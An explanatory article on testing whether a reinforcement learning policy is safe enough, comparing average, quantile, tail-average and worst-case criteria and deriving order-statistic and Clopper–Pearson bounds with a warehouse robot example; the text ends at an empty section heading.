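# Testing whether an agent's policy is safe enough: quantile bounds on returns and the choice of confidence level

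## What a safety test of a policy has to decide

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that picks offers for website visitors, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. Before a policy is put into use, someone has to judge whether it is safe enough. A good average score is not enough to show this, because results vary from run to run and a policy with a high average can still produce a fair number of disasters. One remedy is to set a minimum for a low quantile of the results, such as the score that only 5 percent of runs fall below. The evaluator runs the policy a limited number of times, computes a statistical bound on that quantile, and accepts the policy only if the bound exceeds the minimum. Such a test will sometimes accept an unsafe policy or reject a safe one.

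### Policies, runs and returns

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions. A state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as a mobile robot's position, speed, sensor readings and load. A policy may always give the same action in a given state, or it may assign each action a probability and draw one at random. In current systems the mapping is usually done by a neural network, but an evaluator who works from trial runs doesn't need to inspect the network.

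The environment is stochastic, meaning that what happens next depends partly on chance. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) lists three possible sources of randomness in a robot simulation: the starting conditions, the step from one state to the next, and physical quantities such as friction that nobody knows exactly. Any one of these is enough to make results vary. In the paper's experiments with three simulated robots that run, walk or swim, the physics was deterministic, and all the variation came from a random starting state.

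A trial run (the literature also says rollout or episode) is one complete execution of the policy from start to finish. At each step the agent receives a reward, and the return is the total for the run. Many authors discount later rewards, so that the return is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1; setting γ to 1 gives the plain sum. What makes up one run depends on the application. For Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, a run is the whole history of visits by one user, with a reward of 1 each time the user accepts a recommendation.

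The same policy gives different returns on different runs, so a full description of its performance is a return distribution, which lists every possible return with its probability. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland, 2023) builds its theory on this distribution instead of its average. The distribution describes randomness in the agent's interaction with its environment, not uncertainty about what the environment is like, a distinction that *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) stresses. More trial runs let the evaluator estimate the distribution more accurately, but they don't make the returns vary less. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents uncertainty about the environment with a separate distribution, over the average returns the policy would earn in each environment that might be the real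 one.

### A warehouse robot

A warehouse robot, for example, fetches boxes from shelves and brings them to a packing table. Each run starts when the robot leaves its dock and ends when it returns. A flawless run earns 100 points, and the robot loses points for delays, dropped boxes and passing too close to people. The operator considers a run bad if it scores below the threshold c = 60, and calls the policy unsafe if the share of bad runs is at least the tail level α = 5 percent.

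In symbols, the policy is safe if P(R < 60) < 0.05, where R is the return from a run. If all the returns the policy would ever produce were sorted from worst to best, the return 5 percent of the way up would be the lower quantile, which finance and much of robotics call value-at-risk (VaR). Boundary cases aside, the safety requirement is equivalent to this quantile being at least 60. Alternatives to the quantile include the tail average, which also reflects how bad the bad runs are.

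It is common to classify runs by whether their returns reach a threshold. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) labels a run a failure when its return falls below a set value. For example, a robot told to pick up a cup earns its one point only when it holds the cup firmly. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, instead check several conditions when a simulated aircraft-like vehicle touches down. The landing is good only if position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch and the contact of both landing legs are all within limits. Both methods classify each run as either good or bad.

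Let q be the true share of bad runs for this policy in this warehouse. The evaluator can't observe q directly and has to accept or reject the policy based on n runs, of which k were bad.

A test that treats the observed rate k/n as the true rate q can pass a policy that breaks the limit. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for clearing robot policies before deployment, uses roughly this kind of test, with limits on observed rates. The robot must succeed in at least 92 percent of its grasps, drop the object in at most 3 percent of runs, never collide, and stay within limits on cycle time and missed grasps. If a robot's true drop rate is 5 percent and the evaluator watches 100 runs, the binomial formula gives about a 26 percent chance of seeing three drops or fewer, which would meet the 3 percent limit.

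The gap widens with fewer runs. If our warehouse robot has a true bad share of 10 percent, twice the limit, it has a 12 percent chance of completing 20 runs without a bad one (0.9 to the twentieth power). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that after 20 runs with no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. After 50 such runs it could be as high as 5.8 percent, so even 50 are not quite enough to show that our robot meets its 5 percent limit.

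This arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent, so it matters what the evaluator counts as one observation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, a robot does several jobs in one run without a reset in between, so each job starts from whatever state the earlier ones left behind. Counting the jobs as separate observations would make the evidence look stronger than it is. In the warehouse, a box dropped in the aisle on the third errand also spoils the fourth and fifth, so a round of ten errands is one observation. Even whole runs can be dependent, as *Physical AI* points out, if the same operator set them all up or the robot worked through them without a break.

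### Four outcomes

The policy is either safe or not, and the evaluator either accepts it or does not.

| | Policy is in fact safe (q below 5 percent) | Policy is in fact unsafe (q 5 percent or more) |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Evaluator rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

A safety test can err by passing an unsafe policy, called a false acceptance, or by failing to pass a safe one, called a false rejection. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) explains the general statistical terms for such errors using the comparison of two robot policies. A Type 1 error, or false positive, is announcing that the new policy is better when it is not, and a Type 2 error, or false negative, is missing a real improvement. A safety test starts from the assumption that the policy is unsafe and rejects it only if the data give enough evidence against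 it, so a false acceptance is the Type 1 error.

"Reject" is a slightly misleading word for the bottom row, because it also covers policies with too little evidence of safety, which is different from evidence of danger. After twenty rounds without a failure, an evaluator who wants 95 percent confidence still has to reject the warehouse robot, since 13.9 percent is well above 5. Jiang and Yang add a third verdict, "continue", for such cases. They tested twelve saved versions of their landing controllers on up to 100 simulated landings each, rejected nine, approved one, and had two still undecided after 100 landings. In the warehouse, an undecided policy stays off the floor, so it belongs in the bottom row until more runs settle the question.

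An evaluator can't tell from a single test which cell of the table the result falls in. Measuring the error rates requires repeatedly testing policies whose true quality is known. Vincent and colleagues did this with Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. A policy met the requirement if it kept Ant's body within a set range of heights for the whole run in at least 70 percent of runs, and the permitted rate of false acceptance was 20 percent. They made twenty policies out of random actions, estimated each one's true success rate from 1,000 simulations, and then tested each policy 1,000 times, using ten new runs per test. Every policy that fell short of the requirement passed fewer than 20 percent of its tests.

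This result is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only one column of the table. With those settings, a policy passes if at most one of its ten runs fails. A policy with a true success rate of 90 percent, well above the requirement, still has about a 26 percent chance of failing two or more runs and being rejected. The evaluator chooses the limit on false acceptance directly, and once that limit is set, the rate of false rejection depends on the number of runs and how far the policy exceeds the requirement.

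### Four things "95 percent" can mean

The figure 95 percent turns up all over this literature, attached to at least four different claims.

The share of good runs is a property of the policy. For example, one might claim that, over the long run, 95% of the warehouse robot's rounds score 60 or better. That claim is true or false whether or not anyone has tested the policy.

**The coverage of a bound.** If a hundred teams each ran the robot afresh and computed a 95 percent bound from their own runs, about 95 or more of the bounds would be correct. The 95 percent is the confidence level, written 1−δ, and it is a property of the evaluation method. Vincent and colleagues checked this by recomputing each of their bounds 1,000 times, each time from a new batch of 100 runs. At a confidence level of 80 percent, at least 80 percent of the bounds were correct.

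A prediction interval is a range that will contain the return from a given starting state with a chosen probability. For example, the robot's next round from the north dock will score between 64 and 97 with 95 percent probability. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) constructs such intervals. In one of its examples, from medicine, the interval would give a range of plausible outcomes for a new patient under a treatment policy.

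**The 95 percent can be a share of belief about the reward.** Judging by how experienced staff do the job, 95 percent of the probability lies on scoring rules under which the robot's policy does acceptably well. The figure has this meaning when nobody has written the scoring rule down and the robot has to infer it from demonstrations, as in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017).

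The share of good runs and the coverage are the pair that people mix up most easily, since a test needs both. They move independently. An operator can ask for 99 percent confidence that 90 percent of runs are good, or for 80 percent confidence that 99.9 percent are. Brown and Niekum remark that the confidence level is typically high whatever the task, while the tail level ought to vary with how catastrophic a failure would be. Jiang and Yang's approval rule contains two 95 percents in a single line: approve the controller once there is a 95 percent probability that at least 95 percent of its landings are safe. (Theirs is a Bayesian probability. It refers to the one controller in hand, given the landings seen so far and a starting assumption about how good controllers are, whereas coverage refers to a long series of evaluations.)

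A 95 percent prediction limit for the next run is a weaker guarantee than a 95 percent confidence bound on the 5 percent quantile. Suppose the evaluator makes 19 runs and notes the lowest score. If ties are impossible, the chance that the twentieth run scores lower still is exactly 1 in 20, because each of the twenty runs is equally likely to be the worst. The lowest of the 19 scores is therefore a valid 95 percent prediction limit for the next run. But in about 38 percent of such evaluations (0.95 to the nineteenth power), more than 5 percent of all future runs would score below it. An operator who used this limit as a safety bound on the 5 percent quantile would have about 62 percent confidence in it, not the 95 percent they assumed.

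The uncertainty can also be about the reward. For each scoring rule that fits the demonstrations, Brown and Niekum compute how much lower the policy's average return is than that of the best possible policy, then take a quantile of those losses. Because the quantile is over scoring rules and each loss is based on average returns, it doesn't show how bad individual runs can be. More trial runs would not narrow the uncertainty about the reward, but more demonstrations might. In their example, a hospital robot learning to lift a patient out of bed can ask for more demonstrations when the bound is too loose.

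The letter α has several meanings. For the warehouse robot, it is the tail level. In *Beyond Binary Success*, it is the permitted rate of false positives, and in Gan and colleagues, it is the chance that the interval misses. Brown and Niekum use it for a quantile level of losses, where the cautious values are 0.9 and up.

### What the word "safe" describes

When the bound clears the threshold, the evaluator will want to call the policy safe. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh use the word this way in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), but warn that it expresses "our belief concerning that policy" given the data, not a property of the policy. Theocharous and colleagues repeated this almost word for word in their 2020 work on recommendation systems. Both papers used the average return as their criterion, but the warning applies equally to a quantile.

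The label can therefore change while the policy stays the same. Jiang and Yang compare a controller that lands safely 10 times out of 10 with one that does so 200 times out of 200. Under their rule, if we start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, the probability that the controller meets the 95 percent requirement is about 43 percent in the first case and above 99.99 percent in the second. Both results could come from the same controller, tested at different times. Two warehouses could likewise test identical robots, draw different runs and reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

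Thomas and colleagues also define a safe algorithm as one whose probability of returning a policy below the required performance is at most δ, a property of the procedure that can be guaranteed mathematically in advance. "Belief" is a rather loose word for this guarantee, because it only limits how often an unsafe policy is accepted. The probability that an accepted policy is unsafe also depends on which policies are tested. Suppose 180 policies just over the limit and 20 safe ones are tested at 95 percent confidence. On average, up to 9 of the unsafe policies will pass. If each safe policy has only a 45 percent chance of passing, about 9 of those will pass too, so up to half of the accepted policies will be unsafe. Jiang and Yang's Bayesian rule does estimate the probability that an accepted policy is unsafe, but the estimate is only as good as the match between the rule's starting assumption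 and the policies actually tested.

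## Choosing between the average, a quantile, the tail average and the worst case

The warehouse rule limits how often a round may score below 60 points, but not how far below. Suppose policy A returns 80 in 96 percent of runs and 65 in the rest, while policy B also returns 80 in 96 percent of runs but −100 in the rest, perhaps because the robot drives into a shelf. Both satisfy the rule, since A never scores below 60 and B does so in only 4 percent of runs, but few operators would be happy to treat them alike.

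### Four criteria

Each criterion reduces the return distribution to one number, which the evaluator compares with the threshold. The average, E[R], weights every possible return by its probability. It is 79.4 for A and 72.8 for B.

The lower quantile at tail level α is

q_α = the smallest x for which P(R ≤ x) ≥ α.

Only 4 percent of runs under each policy score below 80, so both policies have a 5 percent quantile of 80.

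The tail average is the mean of the quantiles at all levels from 0 to α:

T_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du.

The tail average is the mean return over the worst 5 percent of runs. For A, these are the 4 percent that return 65 and another 1 percent that return 80, so the tail average is (0.04 × 65 + 0.01 × 80) / 0.05 = 68. The same calculation for B gives −64.

It is tempting to average every return at or below the quantile instead. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, a paper on bank portfolios, show that this shortcut works when returns vary continuously but can fail when they take only a few values. Here the quantile is 80 and every run scores 80 or less, so the shortcut just gives the overall average. For B that is 72.8, and an evaluator would accept the policy in the belief that its tail was fine. Their formula removes the surplus runs:

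T_α = (1/α) × [E(R; R ≤ q_α) − q_α × (P(R ≤ q_α) − α)],

where the first term adds up returns times probabilities for the runs at or below the quantile. For B this is (72.8 − 80 × 0.95) / 0.05, which is −64 again.

The worst case is the lowest return that has any chance of occurring.

| Criterion | Policy A | Policy B | Verdict on B at threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.4 | 72.8 | Accept |
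| 5 percent quantile | 80 | 80 | Accept |
| 5 percent tail average | 68 | −64 | Reject |
| Worst case | 65 | −100 | Reject |

All four criteria accept A. Among those that take probability into account, only the tail average rejects B.

### A quantile limit is a limit on the chance of a bad run

Apart from borderline cases, requiring a 5 percent quantile of at least 60 is the same as requiring that fewer than 5 percent of runs score below 60. Vincent and colleagues point out that an evaluator can therefore test the requirement either by computing a bound on the quantile or by counting bad runs. Control engineers call a limit on the probability of a bad outcome a chance constraint. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) call the probability of a bad run the "outage probability" and give lost data packets in a telephone network as an example.

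To count bad runs, the evaluator only needs to tell them from good ones, so it makes no difference whether a collision scores −100 or −10,000. But the tail average depends on the exact score. If the reward designer had scored B's bad runs at 55, the tail average would be exactly 60 and B would pass. A tail average is therefore only as meaningful as the point scale used to calculate it. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) deals with this by requiring at the outset that all costs be in money.

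A quantile ignores how severe the outcomes below it are, which does more harm when someone uses it to rank policies. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, with costs converted to returns, one policy returns −1, −2 or −3 with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. The other returns −1, −1.99 or −10 billion with the same probabilities. At a tail level of 30 percent, the quantiles are −2 and −1.99, so an agent that maximises the quantile will choose the second policy despite its 20 percent chance of losing 10 billion. Majumdar and Pavone conclude that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not outcomes that vary by degree.

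### What it takes to register severity

Majumdar and Pavone accept the average for tasks without a long tail of bad results. For other tasks they find it hard to defend, and ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. An engineer can make the average more sensitive to crashes by increasing the penalty for them, but then the test result depends on the size of the penalty. For example, policy B would fail a test requiring an average return of at least 60 only if its bad runs returned less than −420.

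At the other extreme, the worst case judges a policy only by its lowest possible return. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car that must never crash would never leave the garage. In a random environment, almost any outcome has some probability, so the worst case is often the lowest return the reward scale allows, for good and bad policies alike. If policy A had a one-in-a-billion chance of returning −100, its worst case would be the same as B's, but its tail average would fall by less than a hundred-thousandth of a point. Trial runs can't establish the worst case either, because a later run may be worse than any so far. The criterion makes more sense for low-level control, such as keeping a robot on a set path, where engineers can often put firm limits on the disturbances.

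The tail average lies between these extremes. It is never higher than the quantile at the same tail level, so a tail-average test is at least as strict as a quantile test with the same threshold. But Vincent and colleagues explain that no finite number of runs can bound the average or the tail average unless the evaluator already knows something about how bad a run can get. Suppose a policy returns 80 except in one run in 100,000, when it returns minus one billion. Its 5 percent tail average is about −200,000, yet an evaluator who watches 1,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of seeing only 80s. The 5 percent quantile is 80 with or without the disaster, so the evaluator can bound it without knowing how bad a run can get.

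One remedy that Vincent and colleagues suggest is to clip the score. With a floor of −100, a bound on the tail average becomes possible, but the billion-point loss now counts as a loss of 100 and the policy's tail average rises to 79.96. Severity below the floor has dropped out of the test. (Disasters this rare call for other tools, such as extreme value methods, which extrapolate from the worst runs on record.)

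A cruder way to account for severity is to set two quantile limits. The operator might require that fewer than 5 percent of rounds score below 60 and fewer than half a percent score below 0. Policy B breaks the second limit by a wide margin. Neither limit requires a floor, but showing that a policy meets the stricter one takes many more runs.

Majumdar and Pavone describe a policy that fails a tail-average limit at the start, although it would pass from every state it could reach one step later. The same can happen in the warehouse, here with a tail level of 50 percent to keep the arithmetic simple. A coin toss sends the robot to the north or the south dock. From the north dock it returns 50 in a quarter of rounds and 70 in the rest, so the worst half of its rounds averages 60. From the south dock it always returns 60. The policy therefore meets a threshold of 60 from either dock, but it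 fails before the toss, when the worst half of all rounds averages 57.5. That half combines the 50s from the north with 60s from the south, whereas the north dock's own worst half combines the 50s with 70s. A limit on the share of bad rounds can't produce this conflict, because if fewer than 5 percent of rounds are bad from each dock, fewer than 5 percent are bad overall.

### The coherence argument

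The best-known objection to value-at-risk comes from finance. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Majumdar and Pavone carry the properties over to robots by imagining an agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate:

- Monotonicity: if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
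- Translation invariance: a fixed extra charge raises the deposit by the amount of the charge.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

Value-at-risk has the first three properties but can violate subadditivity. Suppose each of two robots independently has a 4 percent chance per day of doing 100 euros of damage, and otherwise does none. The agency sets the deposit at the loss that a robot exceeds on no more than 5 percent of days, which is zero for each robot alone. But the chance that at least one of them does damage is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 percent, so the deposit for the pair is 100 euros, more than the sum of the separate deposits. The tail average satisfies subadditivity in this example, since it gives a deposit of 80 euros for each robot and about 103 for the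 pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

Because of this failure, Acerbi and Tasche decline to call value-at-risk a risk measure, and they compare its users to people who read the temperature off a barometer. Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value-at-risk with the tail average in its guidelines on market risk. Roboticists also make this distinction, and the survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) lists the tail average as coherent and value-at-risk as not coherent.

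One reply is that value-at-risk seldom violates subadditivity. In *Subadditivity re–examined*, Danielsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) used theory and simulations to show that it is subadditive in most practical applications, and they see no reason to prefer a more complicated measure on this ground alone. But they studied financial assets, and a robot with one rare, serious accident is more like the two-robot example than a portfolio of shares.

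For an accident limit, a better reply is that the quantile correctly reflects how often the two robots together cause damage, which is on 7.84 percent of days. It would be a mistake to infer that the pair will pass because each robot passes separately. An operator who wants damage on fewer than 5 percent of days across the whole warehouse should set the limit for the whole warehouse, or allow each robot to cause damage on less than 2.5 percent of days.

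Jung and colleagues say that the choice depends on what the user needs. An insurance company setting a premium wants the tail average because it has to know how much the bad cases cost. A self-driving car company that has to guarantee an accident probability wants the quantile. Majumdar and Pavone favour coherent measures but have doubts about subadditivity in some tasks. A humanoid robot may be penalised both for leaning over and for looking away from its target, but it can't do the two separately, so it's unclear what the sum of two separate risks would mean. Coherence is a strong reason to use a coherent measure when someone has to add up losses or set money aside, but a weak one when the requirement is itself a probability.

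### Training a policy to meet a quantile limit

An operator can also build the criterion into training, so that the policy is more likely to pass the test. In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner looks for the policy with the highest average return among those that respect a limit. A common method subtracts a penalty for violations from the average return, with the penalty's weight set by a number called a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while the policy is within it, and the learner adjusts the policy to maximize the average return minus the weighted penalty.

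Researchers in this area usually score task performance and penalties separately, and call a run bad if its total penalty exceeds some maximum. Negating the total penalty turns it into a return, and a run is then bad if this return falls below the negated maximum.

A limit on the average penalty is straightforward to handle because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the learner can work out how much each step contributes. A quantile can't be split up this way. Jung and colleagues therefore add an artificial penalty to every step, chosen so that the average of the enlarged total is close to the quantile of the original one. The right artificial penalty depends on the policy, so they calculate it from the policy before the latest update and keep each update small. They also need the shape of the tail, so they fit the most extreme quantile estimates with a Weibull curve, whose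 tail can thin out quickly or slowly. Their proofs assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so in theory all the randomness comes from the policy's choices.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot travels to a series of goals and receives a penalty point whenever it touches something else. A run lasted up to 1,000 steps and was bad if it collected more than 15 points. When the researchers limited only the average penalty to 15, about 35 percent of runs were bad. When they used quantile training to limit the share of bad runs to 10 or 20 percent, the actual share stayed close to the limit in all three tasks. A rival method called WCSAC limited the tail average, which should have been stricter, but its share of bad runs still exceeded the limit in the two harder tasks. The researchers attribute this to WCSAC's assumption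 that penalty totals follow a bell curve, which made it misjudge the tail.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use neither the artificial penalty nor the fitted curve. They estimate the quantile from each batch of runs, then use the same runs to work out how a small change in the policy would shift probability across that point. The exact formula for the quantile's gradient, the direction in which it changes fastest, also divides by the density of runs at the quantile, which is hard to estimate. They leave the density out, which changes the length of the step but not its direction, because a density is always positive.

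Li and colleagues use a "tilt" to correct a problem with the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the safety constraint. Early in training, the penalty quantile may be several times the limit, so the multiplier rises quickly. Once the policy is safe, the multiplier falls slowly, because the quantile can't go below zero and so is never more than 15 points under the limit. Meanwhile, the robot is too cautious to earn much reward. The tilt makes the multiplier fall roughly ten times as fast as it rises at the start, and the two rates are adjusted as training goes on.

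On versions of the same three tasks, with a target of 95 percent good runs, the new method had an average task return of 14.2 in the easiest task and 12.5 in the middle one, compared with 2.1 and 3.5 for the method of Jung and colleagues. Without the tilt, the new method's returns were 10.3 and 5.3, so the tilt accounts for most of the gain over Jung and colleagues' method in the middle task but not in the easiest. When only the average penalty was limited, fewer than 70 percent of runs were good.

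Some of the new method's extra return came from using up the safety margin. In the two easier tasks, 97 percent of the older method's runs were good, compared with 95 and 94 percent for the new one. In the hardest task, 7 percent of the new method's runs were bad, above the limit of 5 percent. Li and colleagues describe their method as fully meeting the safety requirements, but an evaluator applying the 5 percent limit should reject the policy for the hardest task.

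### The Cantelli bound

Very small limits make training harder. If the permitted share is 2 percent, a batch of 100 runs from a policy at the limit contains about two bad ones, and a learner that relies on the bad runs has almost nothing to go on. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use all the runs instead, through an inequality that requires only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. For returns and any λ above zero, Cantelli's inequality is

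P(R ≤ μ − λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

Setting λ to μ − c, the distance from the mean down to the threshold, gives an upper limit on the share of bad runs. That limit is at most α if

μ − c ≥ σ × √(1/α − 1).

At a tail level of 5 percent, the square root is about 4.36, so the mean has to be at least 4.36 standard deviations above the threshold. If returns were normally distributed, 1.64 would be enough. The first figure is larger because it has to hold whatever the shape of the distribution.

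Policy A has a mean of 79.4, which is 19.4 above the threshold, and a variance of 8.64. The inequality limits its share of bad runs to 8.64 / (8.64 + 19.4²), or 2.2 percent, so A passes. Policy B has a mean of 72.8, which is 12.8 above the threshold, and a variance of about 1,244. Its bound is 1,244 / (1,244 + 12.8²), or 88 percent, so B fails, although its true share of bad runs is 4 percent.

The Cantelli test agrees with the tail average here because, as Tangri and Calliess explain, a policy passes the test exactly when the tail average would clear the threshold for every distribution with the same mean and variance. Every policy that passes the Cantelli test therefore meets the tail-average limit, and every policy that meets the tail-average limit meets the quantile limit.

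Unusually high returns also increase the variance. If a policy that always returns 80 is improved so that it returns 1,000 in 1 percent of runs, it still never returns less than 80, but the Cantelli bound on its share of runs below 60 rises from zero to 91 percent. Majumdar and Pavone similarly object to scores that add the variance to the average cost, because these can favour a controller whose cost is never lower than its rival's and is sometimes higher. The problem matters less for Tangri and Calliess because penalty totals in their tasks can't fall below zero, which limits how much better than average a run can be.

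They trained policies on three simulated tasks with a 2 percent limit on bad runs. In EcoAnt, a four-legged walker has to save its battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target past hazardous areas, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. They ran the training 30 times for each task and averaged the results over the second half of training. The table compares their method with one that limits the tail average.

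| Task | Training limit | Share of bad runs | Repetitions within the 2 percent limit | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | Tail average | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | Tail average | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | Tail average | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

The Cantelli policies were the safest on average in every task but earned less reward in each. In PointGoal, the two methods kept within the limit equally often, so the extra caution had little benefit there. One might still want that caution because a bell curve can greatly underestimate the risk, as it did in EcoAnt. The average penalty there was about six standard deviations inside the limit, for which a bell curve predicts roughly one bad run in a billion, but the actual share was about 0.2%, or two million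 times higher.

The inequality holds for the true mean and variance, which neither a learner nor an evaluator knows. Someone who watches 20 runs of policy B has a 44 percent chance of seeing only returns of 80. In that case the observed mean is 80, the observed variance is zero, and B passes the Cantelli test as if it could never fail. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that their worst-case analysis of training leaves out errors in the estimated mean and variance. A policy trained this way therefore still needs a test on fresh runs, with a bound that accounts for the small number of runs.

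## Computing a bound from trial runs

Suppose the warehouse operator watches 100 independent rounds, and the five lowest scores are 41, 63, 66, 68 and 71. The fifth lowest, 71, is a natural estimate of the 5 percent quantile and is well above the threshold of 60. But if returns vary continuously, this estimate is above the true quantile in about 44 percent of evaluations. A 95 percent lower confidence bound may be too high in at most 5 percent of them, so the evaluator has to use a lower score, chosen using the binomial distribution.

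### From sorted returns to a bound

The evaluator sorts the n returns from lowest to highest, so that R(1) is the worst return and R(n) the best. Statisticians call these sorted values order statistics. The numbering starts at 1, but many programming languages start at 0, so the second-lowest return may have index 1 in the evaluator's code. Vincent and colleagues also start at 1, but they sort costs instead of returns, which puts the worst run last.

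The evaluator wants the highest rank j for which R(j) is at or below the true quantile q_α with probability at least 1−δ.

1. R(j) is at or below q_α exactly when at least j of the n returns are.
2. By the definition of the quantile, each return has a probability of at least α of being at or below q_α.
3. The runs are independent, so the number of returns at or below q_α is at least as likely to reach j as X, a binomial count with n trials and success probability α.
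4. Therefore P(R(j) ≤ q_α) ≥ P(X ≥ j), and the evaluator picks the largest j for which P(X ≥ j) ≥ 1 − δ.

For 100 runs and a tail level of 5 percent, the probabilities are as follows.

| Score used as the bound | Probability that it is at or below the 5 percent quantile |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 99.4% |
| Second lowest | 96.3% |
| Third lowest | 88.2% |
| Fourth lowest | 74.2% |
| Fifth lowest | 56.4% |

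The bound is the second-lowest score, 63. It clears the threshold, so the robot passes even though one round scored 41. An evaluator who mixed up the two numbering conventions and took the third-lowest score would have 88 percent confidence instead of 95.

The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the return distribution or on how complicated the robot is. Ties between returns can only raise the probabilities in the table. Vincent and colleagues note that no other single sorted return would make a better bound, because the next higher one doesn't meet the guarantee.

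### The same test by counting

An evaluator who knows only which runs were bad can use a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If k of n runs were bad, the upper bound on the true share of bad runs is

q̄ = the largest q′ for which P(at most k bad runs out of n, if the true share is q′) ≥ δ.

With one bad run in 100, q̄ is 4.7 percent and the robot meets its 5 percent limit. With two, q̄ is 6.2 percent and the robot fails.

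The sorted returns lead to the same verdicts as the Clopper–Pearson bound. R(j) is at least 60 exactly when at most j − 1 runs score below 60. The rule for choosing j makes j − 1 the largest number of bad runs that is still convincing evidence, meaning that a policy with a bad share of exactly 5 percent would have j − 1 or fewer bad runs in at most 5 percent of evaluations. The Clopper–Pearson bound also clears the limit exactly when there are at most j − 1 bad runs. With sorted returns, the operator can also check other thresholds, since a bound of 63 would clear a threshold of 62 but not one of 65.

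Many textbook formulas for a proportion are less reliable than Clopper–Pearson. The Wald upper limit, for example, is the observed failure rate plus a multiple of its estimated standard error. After 20 runs without a failure, both terms are zero, so the limit is zero too, whereas Clopper–Pearson gives 13.9 percent. Vincent and colleagues list the Wald, Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull intervals among those that don't guarantee the stated confidence.

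### The 59-run rule

The fewest runs that can ever lead to acceptance is the number needed when none of them is bad. A policy whose bad share is exactly α gets through n runs without a bad one with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, and this has to be at most δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

For 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent tail, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59 runs. The evaluator needs more runs if the test allows some of them to be bad.

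| Bad runs allowed | Runs needed | Score used as the bound | Bad runs as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | Lowest | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | Second lowest | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | Third lowest | 1.6% |
| 3 | 153 | Fourth lowest | 2.0% |
| 4 | 181 | Fifth lowest | 2.2% |

*Estimation of a quantile by Wilks' method*, from the documentation for the uncertainty analysis library OpenTURNS, gives the same run counts for an upper limit.

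Between these numbers, extra runs add confidence but no leeway. With 92 runs the bound is still the lowest score, so one bad run is enough to fail the robot, although the actual confidence has risen to 99.1 percent. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes this as a major limitation of the method, because it often makes the limits more extreme than they need to be. An operator who can afford 92 runs should plan for 93. (The plan has to come first, since adding runs until the count looks good breaks the guarantee.)

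A stricter tail level increases the number of runs needed far more than a higher confidence level does. At 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent tail, the minimum is 59 runs. Raising the confidence to 99 percent increases it to 90, while tightening the tail to 1 percent instead increases it to 299. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) gives 459 runs for 99 percent confidence and a 1 percent tail.

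The minimum number of runs, 59, also gives a loose bound. If returns follow a bell curve, the true 5 percent quantile is 1.64 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 59 returns is on average 2.31 standard deviations below the mean, and the fifth lowest of 181 is on average 1.95 below. A safe policy is therefore more likely to pass a test with 181 runs than one with 59.

The statistician Samuel Wilks introduced the method in 1941. According to *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, he was the first to find a satisfactory way to set such limits without knowing the distribution, and Robbins later proved that only order statistics can provide them. The German nuclear safety institute GRS brought the formula into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds*.

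In that field, a run is a computer simulation of an accident. The programs are too slow for engineers to run the huge number of simulations that a direct estimate would need. *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* mentions one application, Westinghouse's ASTRUM method for analysing accidents where a reactor loses its coolant through a large break. Porter, in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its good fit with existing regulation.

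### Why an unsafe policy seldom passes

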